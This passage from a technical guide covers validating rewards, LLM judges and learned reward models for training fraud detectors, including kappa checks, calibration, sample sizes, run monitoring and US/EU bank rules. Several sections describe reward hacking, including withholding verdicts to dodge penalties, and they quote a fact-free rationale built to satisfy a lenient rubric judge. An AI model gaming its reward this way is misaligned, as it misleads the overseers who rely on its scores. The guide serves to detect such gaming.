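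| A right verdict with another case's rationale | Less than with the case's own rationale | The reward measures only length or style |
| Right verdicts on a $5 fraud and a $5,000 fraud | A difference, if larger frauds should count for more | The code cancels out the amount |

Malformed answers matter because the model will learn to produce whatever the program accepts. If the program checks for the word "fraud" anywhere in the response, "This is not fraud" earns the reward on every fraudulent case. On legitimate cases, a correct response that includes "no sign of fraud" earns nothing, so the detector learns to avoid the word in its rationales.

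When wrong verdicts carry a large penalty, a detector can score higher by giving no verdict. If a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one −3 and a missing one 0, a detector with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 by answering. It gets 0 if it keeps writing until it reaches the length limit without giving a verdict.

The $5 test would have exposed the eBay reward function that multiplied by a payment's value and then divided by it. In their later eBay study, Qu and colleagues automatically checked that each candidate function was valid code with the required inputs. This check can't detect this kind of fault, because the faulty code runs normally.

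The team should then run the untrained detector on a few hundred cases and look at rewards and advantages separately for fraudulent and honest ones. Rewards alone can mislead, because GRPO may cancel a class weight after the reward function applies it. A balanced training set can also give an unbalanced training signal. Suppose it has 1,000 cases of each class, and the eight rollouts for each case disagree on 60% of the honest cases but only 15% of the fraudulent ones. With an accuracy reward, the detector learns from 600 honest cases and 150 fraudulent ones.

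Some requirements need testing at the threshold the bank will use. At 85% recall, the labelled-only network of Qu and colleagues stopped 81.6% of the fraud it caught before the card was authorised. At 90% recall, it stopped little of it that early. The reward encourages early blocking on average across the training data, but doesn't guarantee it at a particular threshold.

### Rubrics: compare the judge with fraud analysts

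A judge can apply one criterion well and another badly, so the comparison with analysts has to be made criterion by criterion. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two graders for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its pass rate but chose which cases to pass at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

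For example, suppose an analyst and a judge mark 200 rationales on the criterion "makes no claim that the order record contradicts":

| | Analyst: pass | Analyst: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 172 | 12 | 184 |
| Judge: fail | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of 200 rationales, so $p_o=0.90$. By chance, both would pass 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 of the rationales and both would fail 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, so $p_e=0.836$. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39.

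A judge that passed every rationale would also agree with the analyst 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. The judge in the table is better than that, but it passed 12 of the 20 rationales that contained a false claim, so it isn't good enough to use as a reward. Kappa counts wrong passes and wrong failures alike. Wrong passes are usually more dangerous in a reward, because a detector can learn to write more of the rationales that the judge wrongly passes, so the team should also report the two error rates.

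No single value of kappa makes a judge acceptable. A second analyst should mark the same rationales, because if the two analysts reach a kappa of only 0.45, the criterion is probably too vague and a better judge won't help. Twenty faulty rationales are too few to estimate precisely how often the judge passes them. With 12 passes out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The team can add rationales with planted errors to narrow that range, but it should calculate kappa on the original sample, since kappa depends on how common failures are.

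#### Responses that satisfy only the wording

A good score on ordinary rationales doesn't show how the judge will treat a detector that has learned to please it. One cheap test is to attach the same text to 200 unrelated orders:

> The order shows several risk indicators, including its timing, payment method and delivery details. An innocent explanation is possible, but the evidence as a whole supports the verdict.

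This text contains no facts about any order, but a lenient judge could still give it full marks on the flawed card-order rubric, which required three risk signals, a link to the verdict, an innocent explanation and clear writing. Any points it gets above the score for an empty rationale are for wording. RubricArmor automates the search for such responses, but an analyst who knows the policy can write the first dozen by hand.

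Small edits test whether the judge checks facts. An analyst takes a sound rationale and changes only "the email address is four years old" to "one day old". The score should fall. If it falls for only 130 of 200 such pairs, the judge is missing about a third of the errors. The analyst can also rephrase a rationale without changing its facts. A large change in score then shows that the judge is rewarding style.

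#### Judges that played no part in training

These tests use responses that people thought of, and training may find others. The team should therefore save rollouts throughout a run and have judges from other developers rescore them, with and without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. The pattern of scores points to the fault:

| Training judge | Outside judges, with the rubric | Outside judges, without it | Likely fault |
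|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falling | Any result | The detector is exploiting the training judge |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The rubric leaves out something important |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | None visible to these judges |

Even in the last case, analysts should read some of the highest-scoring rationales. The outside judges also need the complete order record.

### Learned models: test beyond the data they learned from

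A random split of past cases makes a learned reward look better than it is, because orders from the same fraud ring end up in both the training and test sets. The team should fit the model on cases up to one date and test it on later ones, keeping linked accounts in the same set. When the reward is a classifier, the test cases must be old enough for most chargebacks to have arrived. A reward model trained on preferences is tested on new comparisons made by analysts. Some of these should pair a correct verdict that has a plain rationale with a wrong verdict that has a polished one, since an average over ordinary pairs can hide errors on pairs like these.

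Both kinds of model also need a calibration check. Among payments that a classifier scores near 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be fraudulent. A preference-trained model doesn't give a probability for a single response, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, analysts should choose the higher-scoring of two responses 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2 points.

Good calibration overall can hide large errors within customer groups. In this invented example, a classifier has given 1,000 payments a score of 0.4:

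| Customers | Payments | Fraudulent | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Established accounts | 700 | 190 | 27% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The score is right on average but badly wrong for both groups. If answering "fraud" earns the score and answering "legitimate" earns 1 minus the score, then on all 1,000 payments "legitimate" earns 0.6 and "fraud" earns 0.4. Training would teach the detector to approve payments from new accounts, even though most of those payments are fraudulent. If the score were instead too high for a group of honest customers, training would teach the detector to block them.

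To test a reward model on unfamiliar scams, the team can remove one type from the training data entirely, such as callers offering a parcel refund, then refit the model and measure its performance on that type alone. Repeating this for each type gives a rough estimate of how the reward will behave when criminals invent new scams. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the removed scam may resemble the ones that remain.

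### A test on unfamiliar scam messages

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how scam detectors perform on unfamiliar data. They collected 2,742 messages, of which 1,270 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, 615 from image searches and 857 from paid volunteers. They labelled 1,295 as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain, meaning that even an expert couldn't decide without more information, such as the sender's address.

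They tested nine language models from the Mistral, Llama and ChatGPT families, all of them now old, with several prompts. The best result without examples in the prompt was 64.1% accuracy, from a model the paper calls ChatGPT 4o1. Llama 3.1 70B reached 65.3% with ten examples. (The paper reports micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every message has one label and every model gives one answer.)

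Calling every message a scam would be right 47.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B scored only slightly higher, 48.2%, with the simplest prompt. It recognised 98.5% of the scams but only 1.9% of the clean messages.

Topcuoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on 400 messages of each class and tested them on 100 of each. BERT, a language model from 2018 that classifies text but doesn't write it, did best with 59.0%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.3% and Mistral 7B 54.3%. A security company then tested the fine-tuned BERT, and Llama 3.1 70B without fine-tuning, on 59,991 samples of its own:

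| Model | Measure | Public data | Company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | Accuracy | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| | Average recall over the three classes | 59.0% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | Accuracy | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| | Average recall over the three classes | 53.5% | 52.7% |

On the company's samples, BERT did worse than a program that called everything a scam, which would have been right 51.8% of the time. The different mix of classes explains only a little of BERT's drop in accuracy. Its average recall, which gives each class equal weight, still fell by almost 17 points, while Llama's results barely changed.

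Topcuoglu and colleagues conclude that large language models generalise better to unseen scams than fine-tuned models. Their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because it compares a small fine-tuned model with a much larger one that had no fine-tuning, and model size could account for the whole difference. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models would have provided a closer test, but the paper reports no results for them on the company's data. The samples also came from a new source but did not necessarily contain new types of scam. The result does show that a test set drawn from the same collection as the training data can hide a severe weakness.

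The study also used Cohen's kappa to measure how often the models agreed with one another. The strongest models tended to agree most, yet no combination of models beat the best single one. Two strong judges may agree partly because they make the same mistakes, so agreement between outside judges used for rescoring can't replace the analysts' marks.

### How many honest cases does a test need?

The data used in testing rarely have as little fraud as live payments. The 4-billion-parameter model trained by Lin and colleagues has 43.1% recall and a false positive rate of 10.6%. On their test orders, 9.6% of which were fraudulent, about 30% of its alarms were right. Suppose a bank used it where 0.1% of payments are fraudulent. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

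$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.001\times0.431}{0.001\times0.431+0.999\times0.106}\approx0.4\%$$

In a million payments, the model would catch 431 of 1,000 frauds and flag 105,894 honest payments. Reviewers would have to check about 247 alarms for each fraud they found. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.043%.

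Showing that a rate is this low takes many honest cases. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ of them. If its true false positive rate were $f$, the chance of that result would be $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a check of 3,000 honest cases produces no false alarms, the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.1% and 43.1% recall, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives a precision of only 30%. Guaranteeing 50% precision would require roughly 7,000 honest cases with no false alarms. One false alarm in 3,000 cases would raise the bound to 0.16%.

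Published tests can include far too few genuine sites to measure a low false positive rate precisely. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) tested detectors on 19,131 phishing websites and 243 genuine ones. GPT-4.1 recognised 93.9% of the phishing sites, with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, and wrongly flagged seven genuine sites. PhishIntention, an older kind of neural network, wrongly flagged only one, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%. Even if it had flagged none, the rate could be as high as 1.2%.

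GPT-4.1 also answered "uncertain" for 54 of the genuine sites (22%). If uncertain cases go to human reviewers, a model with a low false positive rate can still create a very large review queue, so the test should count referrals separately.

The formula assumes that the honest cases are a random, independent sample of what the detector will face. Ji and Kim used one genuine site for each of 243 brands, which is a poor guide to the small, badly made websites people also visit. Three thousand payments from 50 customers would be nearly as unhelpful, because payments by the same customer are not independent. The bound also applies to each group separately, so a bank that wants to limit false alarms among new customers to 0.1% needs about 3,000 honest new customers in the test. The same calculation applies to missed fraud. ChatGPT 4o1 recognised all six loan scams in the data of Topcuoglu and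 colleagues, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of 39%. The model recognised 67 of 92 online-shop scams, which is much better evidence of a weakness.

### Monitoring a training run

A reward that passed every test can still go wrong during training, because the detector's responses change. Some warning signs are easy to log. If the detector gives one verdict on nearly all cases, it has probably collapsed. If the rollouts within most groups all receive the same reward, the detector has little left to learn from. Changes in response length show when rationales are disappearing or responses are being padded. A mixed reward should have a separate curve for each part, since the total can rise while the accuracy reward falls.

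The most important plot compares the reward with a measure that has no influence on training. For verdicts, this can be recall and false positive rate on held-out cases with mature labels. For rationales, it can be the share that analysts or outside judges find fully supported by the record. Here is an invented run, with 400 rationales checked at each step:

| Training step | Average reward | Rationales fully supported |
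|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 200 | 0.68 | 86% |
| 300 | 0.74 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 77% |

The fall from 86% to 83% could easily be chance, because the difference between two samples of this size has a standard error of about 2.6 points. But 77% is more than three standard errors below the peak, so the team should stop at step 400 and return to the version saved at step 200.

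The stopping rule is best set before the run, because people may be reluctant to stop once they see a rising curve. For this run, the rule could be "stop when the supported share is more than two standard errors below its best value, and keep the best saved version". A stricter rule would stop sooner but would also end more good runs by chance. Verdicts need a separate limit, such as a maximum false positive rate, because better rationales shouldn't make up for wrongly blocking more customers.

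Choosing the highest-scoring of many saved versions also tends to overstate how good that version is. If 20 versions were equally good and each measurement had an independent error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3.7 points better than it was. The final test should therefore use cases that were not used to choose the version.

### Checking again after a change

Changing a prompt can greatly affect how many scams a language model recognises. ChatGPT 4 Turbo recognised 92.2% of the scams collected by Topcuoglu and colleagues when its prompt listed twelve common signs of a scam, but 10.5% when the prompt instead supplied safety ratings for any web links. A judge is also a language model following a prompt, so changing its prompt effectively changes the reward.

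| What changed | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Reward code or weights | Bad test responses; rewards and advantages by class |
| Wording of a criterion | Kappa for that criterion; responses that satisfy only the wording |
| The judge or its prompt | Kappa for every criterion; small factual edits |
| A refitted classifier or reward model | Later periods, customer groups, new scam types and calibration |
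| Share of fraud in the training set | Threshold, and precision at the live base rate |

A store of old rollouts makes most of these checks quicker. Suppose a team keeps eight rollouts for each of 500 cases, which gives 28 pairs of responses per case and 14,000 in all. The team scores the rollouts with the old and new rewards and lists the pairs whose order has reversed. If there are 700, analysts can read a random 100 and decide which order is right. Reversals are a better guide than average scores, because a new judge that lowers every score by the same amount changes the average but not the advantages GRPO computes.

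Old rollouts can't show tricks the detector hasn't learned yet, so the next training run needs the same monitoring as the first. The retrained detector also needs a test on recent cases before it goes live. Even when the bank has changed nothing, reviewers who label a sample of cases each month can find new kinds of fraud before the chargebacks arrive.

### Bank rules on validation in late 2026

In the United States, the main guidance on checking models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but the regulators can still act against unsafe practices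 that result from poor control of models.

The guidance covers statistical models, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but excludes generative AI and simple deterministic rules. It therefore covers a conventional fraud classifier used as a reward, but not a language-model detector or judge, and most likely not the code for an accuracy reward. Banks still have to decide on suitable controls for the systems it excludes.

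For models within its scope, the guidance describes validation as a review of the design, a comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. Validation normally comes before first use, and the reviewers should be independent enough to object. Testing may include later time periods. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The guidance also mentions the combined risk of models that depend on the same data or assumptions. A detector trained on a classifier's score carries this risk, because a bank that runs both doesn't have two independent checks on a payment.

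The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, covers generative systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework it issued to its examiners on 4 November. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for artificial intelligence.) According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework covers fraud detection but creates no new requirements. Under the framework, a single validation may not be enough when a system's outputs vary from run to run, or when a new prompt, a model update or a vendor's modification changes its behaviour, all of which apply to a judge.

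Examiners may look more closely at systems that release fraud holds, and riskier uses may call for more rigorous testing, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The same outlet's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions and have a procedure for suspending it. For a trained detector, sensible records would include the versions of the reward code, rubric, judge and training labels used to train it.

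The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets duties for them on testing, data quality and human oversight. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it doesn't impose those duties on a payment-fraud detector. A bank that also used the detector's score to decide who gets a loan could no longer rely on this exception.
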